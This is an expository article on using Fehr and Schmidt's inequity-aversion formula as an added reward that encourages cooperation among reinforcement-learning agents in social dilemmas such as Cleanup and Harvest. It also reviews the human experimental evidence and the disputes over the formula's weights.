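# Inequity aversion as an added reward for cooperation between learning agents

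## Social dilemmas and agents that learn from reward

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes, whether one comes out behind or ahead. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt expressed it as a formula in 1999 to account for people's behaviour in laboratory games, where they often give up money for fairness. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built the formula into software agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent normally learns from the reward a game gives it. The formula subtracts a penalty from that reward when the agent earns less or more than the others. The researchers hoped this would lead groups of agents to cooperate in games where purely self-interested learners do badly.

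Those games are social dilemmas. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a review of the psychological research, defines the term by two conditions. Each individual does better by defecting, the selfish choice, than by cooperating, no matter what everyone else does, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. In one of its examples, the city of Eugene, Oregon, asks residents to cycle or walk during a pollution alert. Each resident is better off driving, because a single car adds almost nothing to the smog, but if they all drive, they all breathe worse air than if they had all cycled.

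Hughes and colleagues sort such situations into two types. In a public goods dilemma, individuals must give something up to provide a good that everyone shares. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) describes the usual laboratory version, in which four people get 20 tokens each. Whatever they put into a common pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the four. Each token returns only 0.4 of a token to the person who put it in, so that person always ends up with more by keeping it. But if all four put in everything, each leaves with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

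In a commons dilemma, individuals must hold back from depleting a shared resource. Dawes gives a numerical example based on the shared pasture that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. Ten herdsmen each graze one 1,000-pound bull. Adding an eleventh bull would reduce every animal's weight to 900 pounds. The herdsman who adds it would then own 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, while the herd's total weight would fall from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. A remedy that gets agents to do unrewarded work may not stop them from overusing a shared resource, so it makes sense to test it on both types of game.

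### Reading a Schelling diagram

A small table of payoffs fully describes a dilemma between two players, but the table becomes unmanageable with five or ten. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling used a simpler graph for cases where each person has two options and only the number of people choosing each one matters. He plotted two curves against the number of other players who cooperate. One curve shows a player's payoff for cooperating, and the other shows the payoff for defecting.

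A game in Dawes's review makes a convenient example. Each of five players can either keep 8 dollars or have the experimenter give 3 dollars to each of the other four. The curves run through these points:

| Other players who give | Payoff for giving (dollars) | Payoff for keeping (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 |

The curve for keeping is always 8 dollars above the curve for giving, so a player earns more by keeping, no matter what the others do. Both curves rise to the right because each additional giver benefits everyone else. If all five players follow their own interest and keep, each gets 8 dollars (the left end of the upper curve), although each would have gotten 12 if all had given (the right end of the lower curve).

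Schelling also looked for the smallest group that gains by cooperating even if nobody else joins, which in this game is four players. If four players give, they receive 9 dollars each, a dollar more than if everyone kept, while the fifth player, who keeps, receives 20. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls the size of this group the minimum viable coalition, and notes that dilemmas with a larger minimum viable coalition generally take more coordination to resolve.

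Hughes and colleagues use a looser definition than Dawes's for games that unfold over time. A player must earn more reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, or than when they cooperate and are exploited by defectors. Defecting must also earn more than cooperating either when few others cooperate, which Hughes and colleagues call fear, or when many do, which they call greed. Dawes's giving game has both, but a game with fear alone also qualifies, even if cooperating becomes the better choice once most others cooperate.

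### Agents that learn from reward

A player in the giving game decides once, but the agents in this research move around a small two-dimensional world for about a thousand steps and have to learn how to cooperate. The mathematical model is a Markov game. At every step the world is in some state, such as a particular arrangement of agents and apples. Each agent observes part of that state and picks an action. The actions of all the agents, together with chance, determine the next state, and each agent receives its own numerical reward. An agent's policy is its rule for acting, which gives the probability of each possible action given what the agent observes. A Markov game whose policies fit the definition above is a sequential social dilemma.

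An agent learns by adjusting its policy to collect more reward over time. It tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward it receives now, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, the default in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent as much.

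The agents are independent learners, meaning that each one learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. This keeps the method simple, but each agent's surroundings keep changing as the other agents update their policies. Hughes and colleagues trained their agents with a method called A3C, in which a neural network estimates how much reward to expect from a given point, and actions that turn out better than the estimate become more likely. Many newer studies use a related method called PPO.

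Extrinsic reward is what the game gives the agent, such as 1 for an apple. Intrinsic reward is a bonus or penalty that the designer adds inside the agent, such as the fairness penalty. Dawes drew much the same distinction for people, between the payoffs of a situation and the utilities that govern someone's choice. He argued that monetary payoffs can pose a dilemma even when a person faces none, because that person has a conscience or some concern for others. Intrinsic reward is meant to play the role of conscience for a learning agent by changing the total reward it learns from while leaving the rules of the game the same.

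Without such an addition, independent learners face two difficulties. First, an agent gains from defecting immediately and easily connects the gain with the action that produced it, but the harm comes much later, after hundreds of other actions, and discounting shrinks it. Second, the harm falls on the whole group, so the defector bears only a fraction of it, and even an agent that learned that defecting causes the harm could not save the resource alone.

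An experiment by Perolat and colleagues helps to separate these difficulties. They placed a single agent on a small map where apples regrow only near other apples, and where a player moving at random sometimes eats them all. The agent learned to harvest at a sustainable rate, so delay alone did not prevent it from learning restraint, at least on that map. On a larger map with many agents, each agent got better at finding apples, and together they stripped the map so fast that they gathered less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random at the start of training. Returns later recovered, mainly because the agents learned to use a beam to remove rivals from the game for 25 steps, which left fewer agents eating at any one time.

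The failure does not seem to be limited to older learning methods. In *SocialJax*, a suite of fast re-implementations of such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents first on their own rewards and then on a reward shared by the whole group. In the public goods game, the average return was 0 with individual rewards and 970 with the shared reward. In the open version of the commons game, it was 67 with individual rewards and 420 with the shared reward.

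### Cleanup and Harvest

Those two games are based on the pair that Hughes and colleagues used to test the fairness penalty. In each of the original games, five agents share a grid, and each agent sees a 15-by-15 window of it. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

Cleanup is the public goods dilemma. Apples grow in a field, and a river some distance away supplies the field with water. On each step waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apple growth falls in a straight line as waste builds up and stops altogether when there is too much. Each episode starts just past that point, so nobody can eat until somebody has cleaned. Agents clean with a beam, which pays them nothing and keeps them away from the apples. (The paper's supplement gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125 times the river's saturation with waste. Taken literally,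 that would make a filthy river the best one for apples. It contradicts the rest of the description and is presumably a slip.)

Harvest is the commons dilemma, and it has no river and no work to do. The chance that an apple regrows in an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing nearby changes |
|---|---|---|
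| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An agent that eats one of the two apples in a patch immediately gains a reward of 1, but the empty spots beside them then refill four times more slowly. If an agent eats the last apple in an isolated patch, no apples regrow there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. The earlier game of Perolat and colleagues had the same structure, but its apples regrew faster at most densities, so apple counts from the two games cannot be compared directly.

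Agents in both 2018 games can also punish each other with a fining beam. A hit takes 50 units of reward from the target and 1 from the sender, while a miss takes nothing from either. Hughes and colleagues included the beam because costly punishment matters so much in human dilemmas of this sort. No agent receives the lost reward, so each hit removes as much reward from the group as 51 apples provide.

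Hughes and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram for each game to check that it is a social dilemma. Nobody can work out by hand what counts as cooperating over a thousand steps, so they changed the rules to control which agents cooperated. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by stopping them from gathering apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage them to clean. The resulting curves satisfy the definition of a social dilemma, but they depend on the agents' policies as much as on the games, and other policies give somewhat different curves.

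Guo and colleagues, for instance, used agents trained on a shared reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual rewards as defectors. They found greed in the public goods game, where apples grew only if there were at least three cleaners. In the commons game, Harvest, they found fear. A single defector could do severe harm on the open map by eating the last apples in each patch, but an agent whose companions all cooperated did better by cooperating too. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports instead that an individual agent has a motive to defect in both games, and that even exploited cooperators earn more than they would if everybody defected. In all three studies, the group gains from cooperation. It is less settled how strongly an agent is tempted to defect in Harvest when its companions already cooperate.

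Both games remain standard tests. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses versions of them and keeps the 1-to-50 fine in the commons game. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scrambles the maps, hides some of the rules, and tests large language models instead of agents trained from scratch. Every team still eventually exhausted the apples in the commons game.

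### Measuring how a group does

One agent's score is a poor measure of how well its group is doing, and the group's total can also leave out a lot. Perolat and colleagues therefore introduced a set of measures, and Hughes and colleagues adopted most of them.

Collective return is the total extrinsic reward that the group earns. It excludes the fairness penalty, so a larger or smaller penalty does not directly change it. The 2018 paper describes it sometimes as a total and sometimes as an average over players, and its formula divides the total by the length of the episode. These versions rank results in the same order when groups are the same size and play for the same time. Fines count, so a group can eat many apples and still have a low collective return. For Harvest, Hughes and colleagues report apples eaten separately, and for Cleanup they also count the squares of waste that agents clear.

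Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the statistic economists use for income inequality. If agent i earns Rᵢ over an episode and there are N agents, then

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

If five agents earn 100 each, equality is 1. If one earns 500 and the other four earn nothing, the differences add up to 4,000, the denominator is 5,000, and equality is 1 − 4,000/5,000 = 0.2. The scale works only when no return is negative. Two agents with returns of 100 and −50 score −0.5, and a fine of 50 can easily push an agent's return below zero.

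Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect positive rewards. In a 1,000-step episode, a group that collects apples at a steady pace scores about 500, and one that strips the map evenly over the first 200 steps and then collects nothing scores about 100. A group that collects only one apple, at step 900, scores 900, so sustainability means little without the collective return.

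## What experiments with people show about inequity aversion

By the late 1990s, economists had found that people share money fairly evenly in some laboratory games and behave almost entirely selfishly in others. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt tried to explain both results with the formula that Hughes and colleagues later borrowed. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that some people care only about their own payoff, while others are inequity-averse.

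### The formula

In a game with n players, where player i receives a payoff of xᵢ, they write player i's utility (how much the outcome is worth to that player) as

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over all the other players. The α term is the penalty for being behind. It adds up the gaps between player i and everyone who earned more. The β term does the same for everyone who earned less, and is the penalty for being ahead. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the penalties from growing merely because the group is larger.

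Suppose a player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 earns 10 dollars, while three others earn 14, 10 and 4. Being 4 dollars behind one player lowers the value of the outcome by 4/3, or about 1.33 dollars. Being 6 dollars ahead of another lowers it by 0.6 × 6/3, or 1.20 dollars. The outcome is therefore worth about 7.47 dollars to this player. The gap of 10 dollars between the richest and poorest players has no separate effect, since the formula only compares this player with each of the others.

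Fehr and Schmidt restrict the weights so that β is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than α. To see why β must be below 1, suppose there are two players and player i is ahead. Giving the other player a dollar costs i a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so the penalty falls by 2β. At β = 0.5 the two effects cancel, and i is indifferent between keeping the dollar and giving it away. Throwing the dollar away narrows the gap by only one, so at β = 1 i would be willing to destroy money just to reduce the lead. Fehr and Schmidt considered this very implausible. They also excluded negative values of β, which describe people who enjoy being ahead. They believed such people exist but argued that they would have almost no effect on the outcomes of the games in question.

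There is no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind will pay a dollar if doing so takes at least (1 + α)/α dollars from the person ahead, which is 1.25 dollars when α = 4. Fehr and Schmidt based their assumption that α is at least as large as β mainly on a 1989 study by George Loewenstein and colleagues, who asked people to rank divisions of money between themselves and someone else. People strongly disliked being behind, and many also disliked being ahead, though less.

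### The behaviour it was meant to explain

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Of 875 offers that Fehr and Schmidt compiled, 71 per cent were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. Responders often rejected low offers. Large stakes did not change the pattern much. In an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income, 57 per cent of offers were still between 40 and 50 per cent. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing.

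The formula explains the rejections through α. Accepting a share s below half gives the responder a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), while rejecting gives 0. The responder therefore rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is 20 per cent at α = 1/3 and a third at α = 1. A proposer whose β is above 0.5 offers half because they dislike being ahead. A proposer with a lower β offers less, but still has to consider what the responder is likely to reject.

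Competition removes almost all of this fairness. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a version in four countries in which nine proposers made offers at once and a single responder could accept or reject the highest. After five or six rounds, offers had risen so high that the responder received the whole sum. Fehr and Schmidt show that their formula predicts this for any permitted weights. A proposer who refuses to outbid the others cannot make the outcome equal, because another proposer will win instead. A proposer who bids slightly more can earn something and end up with more than the other proposers. Even people who care strongly about inequality may therefore act selfishly when no one person can prevent it.

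Public goods games show a similar contrast. Fehr and Schmidt collected twelve sets of results from 1,042 people who played such games over several rounds. In the final round, 73 per cent contributed nothing. Fehr and Simon Gächter then ran a version in which players could see what the others contributed and pay to reduce one another's earnings. In its final round, about 80 per cent of players contributed everything they had. The same people contributed almost nothing when they played without the option to punish.

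The formula does badly in the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give another, who cannot refuse. It predicts that people with β below 0.5 give nothing and people with β above 0.5 give half. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 per cent of people gave something in between. They suggest that the dislike of being ahead may weaken as the gap narrows, which would make intermediate gifts possible, but they keep the linear version because it is simpler.

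They also acknowledge that the model describes the behaviour people settle into after several rounds but cannot explain how they come to behave that way. This limitation matters for learning agents because they start from nearly random behaviour, and a proof that a cooperative outcome would be stable does not show that they will reach it.

### When an inequity-averse player contributes

In the public goods game with four players and 20 tokens each, each player receives a = 0.5 for every token in the common pot. The table shows how much a player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 values contributing everything and keeping everything.

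| What the other three do | Player's choice | Tokens earned | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | Contribute | 40 | 40 |
| All contribute | Keep | 50 | 38 |
| Two contribute, one keeps | Contribute | 30 | 23.3 |
| Two contribute, one keeps | Keep | 40 | 32 |
| None contributes | Contribute | 10 | −10 |
| None contributes | Keep | 20 | 20 |

When everyone else contributes, keeping the 20 tokens earns the player 10 more but puts them 20 ahead of each of the others. At β = 0.6 the penalty for that lead is 12, so contributing is better. More generally, each token held back gains the player 1 − a and adds β to the penalty. The player therefore matches others' full contributions only if β is greater than 1 − a, that is, if a + β exceeds 1.

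A single free rider changes the calculation because α now enters it. With k free riders in the group, each token the player contributes costs 1 − a in money and also puts them one token further behind each free rider. The only benefit is to avoid being ahead of the remaining n − 1 − k contributors. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if

β(n − 1 − k)/(n − 1) ≥ (1 − a) + αk/(n − 1),

which rearranges to

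k/(n − 1) ≤ (a + β − 1)/(α + β).

Fehr and Schmidt state the condition as a strict inequality, and the player is indifferent when the two sides are equal. In the example, one free rider among the other three players makes the left-hand side 0.333, which exceeds the right-hand side of 0.1/1.6, or 0.0625. The player therefore stops contributing, which gives the remaining two more reason to stop. With the same weights and the same return per token, a group would need at least 17 members before the others could keep contributing despite one free rider.

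Different weights would not let cooperation survive the free rider in the group of four. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the right-hand side is always less than a/2, which is 0.25 here. A larger β helps, but a larger α makes cooperation more fragile, because the contributors resent the free rider more. Even when inequity aversion makes cooperation stable, it may not be the only stable outcome. The last two rows of the table show that if nobody contributes, nobody wants to be the first to do so, even in a group where all four would happily contribute together.

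The order of moves also affects cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player version of the game, cooperation requires a + β to exceed 1 for both players if they choose at the same time. If one moves first, even a completely selfish first mover has a reason to cooperate with an inequity-averse partner, because the partner will cooperate only if the first mover does. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously.

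### How many people would cooperate

To find out how often groups should succeed, Fehr and Schmidt needed to know how α and β vary between people. They chose values that roughly reproduced the offers and rejections in ultimatum games:

| Share of people | α | β | Smallest share accepted | Share offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
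| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

In this population, only the 40 per cent with β = 0.6 would contribute at a = 0.5. Contributions can last only if all four members of a group are of this kind, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or 2.56 per cent. The model therefore predicts that contributions almost always collapse, which fits the 73 per cent who gave nothing but doesn't explain the other 27 per cent. Assuming that everyone is selfish gives nearly the same prediction, so this game provides little evidence for inequity aversion in particular.

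Punishment changes the prediction because it gives people who hate being behind a way to narrow the gap. Suppose the return is 0.4, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, and removing a token from another player costs the punisher 0.2 tokens. If everyone contributes 20 tokens, each player earns 32. If one player keeps everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24. A contributor can now spend 5 tokens to remove 25 from the free rider, leaving both with 19. The free rider then earns less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing.

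The threat works only if the contributor would carry it out. For someone with α = 4, punishing raises utility from about −2.7 to 5.7, even though it costs money and leaves them behind the two contributors who did not punish. For someone with α = 1, it lowers utility from 17.3 to 15.7, so they would not punish alone. Two people with α = 1 would punish together, because they share the cost and neither falls as far behind. Fehr and Schmidt call such people conditionally cooperative enforcers. An enforcer also needs a + β to be at least 1, or they would not want to contribute.

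Under the assumed distribution, 34.4 per cent of randomly drawn groups of four contain at least one person with α = 4. Another 26.7 per cent contain nobody with α = 4 but at least two people with α = 1. Together these make up the 61.1 per cent of groups in which Fehr and Schmidt calculate that full cooperation can be stable, compared with 2.56 per cent for the usual game without punishment. A large α, which undermines cooperation when people can only contribute or withhold, now helps to sustain it. (The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest is much cheaper to use, at 0.02 units of reward for each unit it removes.)

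Even with punishment, it is still possible that everyone free rides. Fehr and Schmidt argue that people will settle on full contribution because it is efficient and gives everyone the same payoff. This seems reasonable for identical players, but it is an extra assumption about which outcome people will choose. They expected cooperation to be harder when the public good is worth much more to some players than to others, because equal contributions then no longer lead to equal payoffs. With enough asymmetry, they predicted, even punishment could not sustain cooperation.

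### Did they fit the weights to the results?

The value of 0.6 for the highest β started a long dispute. An equal offer in the ultimatum game shows only that the proposer's β is at least 0.5, so any value from 0.5 to 1 would fit the offers equally well. But an enforcer in Fehr and Gächter's experiment needs a β of at least 0.6, because the return there was 0.4. If Fehr and Schmidt had chosen 0.59, nobody in their assumed population would have met this condition, and the 61.1 per cent would have been zero.

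Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, argued that this was no coincidence. He pointed out that one of the market games also required β to be below 0.83 for selfish proposals to emerge, and 0.6 satisfied both requirements. He also objected to the pairing of high α with high β. The calculation for the punishment game depends on some people having both, but the ultimatum data that Fehr and Schmidt used contain separate information about proposers and responders, so they cannot show whether anyone does. In Shaked's view, researchers who use an experiment's results to choose their weights can show at most that the weights are compatible with that experiment, and cannot claim to have explained it.

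Fehr and Schmidt had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005). They described a weight of 0.6 as "just sufficient, but very tight" for the punishment game and said they had not tried to hide this. They thought 0.6 was more plausible than 0.8. A person with a weight of 0.6 gives up a dollar only if a poorer player gains at least about 67 cents, while a person with a weight of 0.8 would do so for a gain of 25 cents. They also found it plausible that people who care a lot about one kind of inequality care about the other, and assumed a perfect correlation for simplicity. They agreed that the evidence from the punishment game might not be very strong, but noted that a range of weights would fit it and that they had called the exercise a rough first test.

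Shaked is right that the match with the punishment experiment shows that one set of weights can fit several results, which is weaker than predicting a new result from old ones. Some of his other objections matter less. For example, he notes that the proof for the punishment game assumes that everyone is either an enforcer or completely selfish, whereas 30 per cent of the assumed population falls in between. That gap looks repairable, since people with a mild dislike of inequality would still lose by free riding and would have no reason to interfere with the punishment. An early accusation that Fehr and Schmidt had misapplied their own theorem turned out to concern a misprinted inequality sign, and their proof covers the disputed case.

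The argument continued when Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the theory as a case study in how the field should tighten its standards. They accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the weights whenever new data required it. Three later papers on employment contracts did use a different population, in which 60 per cent of people were completely selfish and 40 per cent had α = 2 and β = 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that the contract games were too laborious to solve with four types of people, and that they had used the same simplified population in all three papers. They also said they had never claimed that the ultimatum data identified a unique distribution.

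In one of the contract experiments, an employer offered a wage, a worker chose how hard to work, and the employer could then pay a voluntary bonus. The simplified model predicted an average effort of 5.4, close to the observed 5.2, but it predicted an average bonus of 6.2 when employers actually paid 10.4. Many employers paid a bonus too small to equalise earnings, and some paid different bonuses for the same effort on different occasions. Fehr and Schmidt accept that the model predicts individual behaviour less well than averages, but they defend it as a simple tool for understanding the main patterns.

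Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called Binmore and Shaked's critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked replied that neither response had disputed any of their factual claims. They also stressed how much cooperation falls with experience. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a little under half of inexperienced people defect, but about 90 per cent do so after around ten trials. The original model covers only settled behaviour, so it does not explain this decline. It is compatible with widespread defection at the end, but so is the assumption that everyone is selfish. Binmore and Shaked concede that inequity aversion predicts no worse than pure selfishness in the market games and in public goods games without punishment. Only the punishment game clearly favours inequity aversion, and the model's choice of weights is most open to criticism there.

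### Rival explanations

Even if people are not selfish, something other than inequity aversion may motivate them. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a similar model in which people compare themselves only with the group's average payoff. Someone who earns 10 while two others earn 5 and 15 is at the average, so this theory predicts no discomfort. Fehr and Schmidt's formula subtracts a penalty for each gap. The two theories can make different predictions about whom a person wants to punish, because a contributor who compares individual payoffs has a reason to single out the free rider.

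Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin put more emphasis on the welfare of the group. Suppose someone with 10 dollars can raise a richer person's payoff from 12 to 20 at no cost. A person who wants the group to do well would do it, while a person with a positive α would refuse because it puts them further behind. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel tested the alternatives in simple experiments where people chose between ways of dividing money. They considered concern for the worst-off as well as for the total. In their 2009 reply, Fehr and Schmidt cite the work of both pairs as evidence that people want to increase the group's overall welfare. They add that inequity aversion plays only a limited role in some of the experiments, but that in others a substantial share of people make choices that fit it.

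People also respond to how others treat them. An ultimatum responder may reject a low offer to punish an unkind proposer rather than because the payoffs are unequal. The 1999 formula has no term for intentions, but Fehr and Schmidt argue that α and β can stand in for them, since people usually judge someone's intentions by how unequal the result is. This lets the formula cover more human behaviour, but a measured α may then combine a dislike of being behind with a wish to retaliate.

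*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of three decades of research, puts several of these motives into one formula, which gives the other player's payoff one weight when a person is behind and another when the person is ahead. An altruist has positive weights in both cases, a spiteful person has negative weights in both, and an inequity-averse person has a negative weight when behind and a positive one when ahead. Inequity aversion can therefore explain why the same person gives money away in one game and pays to destroy someone else's in another, which neither altruism nor spite can explain alone. The review concludes that a considerable majority of people are either inequity-averse or altruistic and that predominantly selfish people are a minority. Because that majority includes altruists, the evidence that people have some concern for others is much stronger than the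 evidence for inequity aversion in particular.

### Measured weights

Researchers have since estimated α and β directly from people's choices. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They put the average α at 0.467, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value is between 0.302 and 0.642. The average β is 0.331, with a corresponding range of 0.266 to 0.396. The population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999 has a similar average β, 0.315, but its average α of 0.85 is nearly twice the pooled estimate.

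It is much less clear that α exceeds β. In 83 of the 140 cases where researchers estimated both, α was no larger than β. Nunnari and Pozzi also calculated averages that correct for the possibility that journals are more likely to publish some results than others. These reverse the order, although they found no compelling evidence of such a bias. The type of experiment makes an even greater difference:

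| Estimate | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.467 | 0.331 |
| Weighted average, corrected for publication bias | 0.340 | 0.400 |
| Simple average, games in which other players also act | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Simple average, one person choosing alone | 0.12 | 0.31 |

People appear to mind being behind much more in games such as the ultimatum game, where someone else may have put them there, than when they simply choose between divisions of money. Being ahead seems to bother them more in the individual choices. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that the α measured in games includes a desire to reciprocate, and that people may feel more uncomfortable about being ahead when the outcome is entirely their own doing. On average, the assumption that α is at least as large as β holds in interactive games but fails in individual choices.

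The estimates include more exceptions than the original restrictions allow. α was zero or negative in 57 of 145 estimates, and β was zero or negative in 21 of 144. A negative α means that people were glad to see someone richer earn more, as they would be if they cared about the group's total. The two weights were also almost uncorrelated across the estimates (0.04), which undermines the perfect correlation that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for the punishment game. Nunnari and Pozzi cite several studies that reached similar conclusions. Most of the data come from college students, and the estimates vary widely between studies, so a single average should not be treated as a fixed human trait.

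Asking people how they feel gives a result closer to the original theory. In *Estimating Social Preferences Using Stated Satisfaction* (Diaz, Houser and colleagues, 2021), people rated their satisfaction with payments that kept their own amount the same and varied another person's. The ratings significantly supported Fehr and Schmidt's model. However, they do not show how much people would pay to change the outcome, which determines whether they contribute.

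Someone with the pooled average β of 0.331 would not contribute in either of the public goods games above. Even if everyone else cooperated fully, they would contribute only if the return were above 0.669 per token, and the games returned only 0.5 and 0.4. Groups that sustain cooperation through inequity aversion must therefore rely on members who dislike being ahead far more than the average person does, or on members who are willing to punish.

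## How the fairness penalty works in a game played over time

Computer scientists gave Fehr and Schmidt's formula to learning agents well before 2018, calling them Homo Egualis agents. *Homo Egualis Reinforcement Learning Agents for Load Balancing* (Verbeeck, Parent and Nowé, 2003) used them to divide computing jobs between processors. The agents occasionally told each other how well they were doing, and learned to switch between outcomes that favoured different agents so that payoffs evened out over time. When the jobs were small, the agents learned to play well without communicating.

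*Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2014) describes earlier experiments that applied the formula to bargaining. Up to 100 agents took turns demanding a share of a sum, and the last agent got whatever remained. The formula determined the smallest amount each agent would accept. The agents found and kept agreements similar to those that people reach. The paper's newer experiments did not use the formula. Instead, agents played in pairs and learned from a few agents with fixed, human-like strategies. Tuyls later worked on the 2018 DeepMind paper.

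Each round of bargaining ends with a payoff for every player, so the formula can be applied to those payoffs. In Cleanup and Harvest, the payoffs aren't complete until the episode ends, and agents collect rewards at different times before then. One agent may eat apples at steps 40 and 55, while another eats them at steps 47 and 60. The designer has to decide when to compare their rewards.

### Comparing too early or too late

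The simplest choice, applying the formula to the rewards of each step, would give two agents that share equally by taking turns the same total penalty as a pair in which one agent takes everything. For example, if one apple appears beside two agents at every step, they could take turns eating it, or one of them could eat every apple. In both cases, one agent receives 1 and the other receives 0 on every step, so their combined penalty for each step is α + β.

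The designer could instead compare the totals at the end of the episode. This would measure inequality correctly, but the penalty would come too late to be much use. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004 per cent as much as an immediate one. The agent would also have to learn which of its thousand actions had caused the penalty. The same difficulty keeps independent learners from learning that their actions harm the apples.

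Hughes and colleagues took a middle course and compared running sums of recent rewards. Each agent j has a smoothed reward eⱼ, which changes at every step t according to

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where rⱼ(t) is the extrinsic reward at that step, γ is the discount factor, and λ is another number that the designer chooses. The product γλ is the fraction of the old sum that survives each step. If it is 0.975, an apple adds 1 to the smoothed reward when the agent eats it, 0.975 one step later, and about half an apple 27 steps later. After 100 steps only 8 per cent of it is left. In the version that Mohamed and colleagues use, the sum also restarts at the beginning of every episode.

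The smoothed rewards then take the place of the payoffs in the two penalty terms. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [αᵢ/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [βᵢ/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

Hughes and colleagues call uᵢ the subjective reward. Only the penalties use smoothed rewards. The agent still receives the reward for an apple once, when it eats the apple.

The published version of this equation has a misprint in its last term, which subtracts one smoothed reward of agent j from another and omits agent i's. The term should compare eᵢ with eⱼ, as it does in the equation above, in Mohamed and colleagues' version, and in *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026). An earlier draft of the same paper, *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), has a different formula, which multiplies each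 agent's smoothed sum by that agent's reward at the current step. With that formula, all penalties would disappear on any step when no agent earned or lost anything. Later researchers have used the published formula with the misprint corrected.

In the example with two agents and one apple per step, if γλ = 0.975 and the agents take turns, their smoothed rewards differ by at most about 0.51 once the sums have settled. If one agent eats everything, its smoothed reward approaches 40 while the other's stays at 0. The penalty for taking turns is therefore about 80 times smaller than the penalty for a monopoly.

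Taking turns avoids the penalty only if the turns are short. Suppose two agents in Cleanup swap jobs every 200 steps, and whoever is in the apple field eats one apple every five steps. They finish with equal totals. But by the end of each shift, the agent in the field has a smoothed reward close to 8, while the cleaner's is close to 0 because the apples it ate during its last shift in the field have almost no weight left. The formula compares recent rewards, so it discourages long shifts even when they are fair over the whole episode.

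### What the agents have to know

Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe every player's smoothed reward at every step. The penalties depend on these smoothed rewards, so an agent that could not see them would find its own rewards hard to predict. Two situations could look identical in its 15-by-15 window but bring very different penalties, depending on what agents outside the window had recently eaten.

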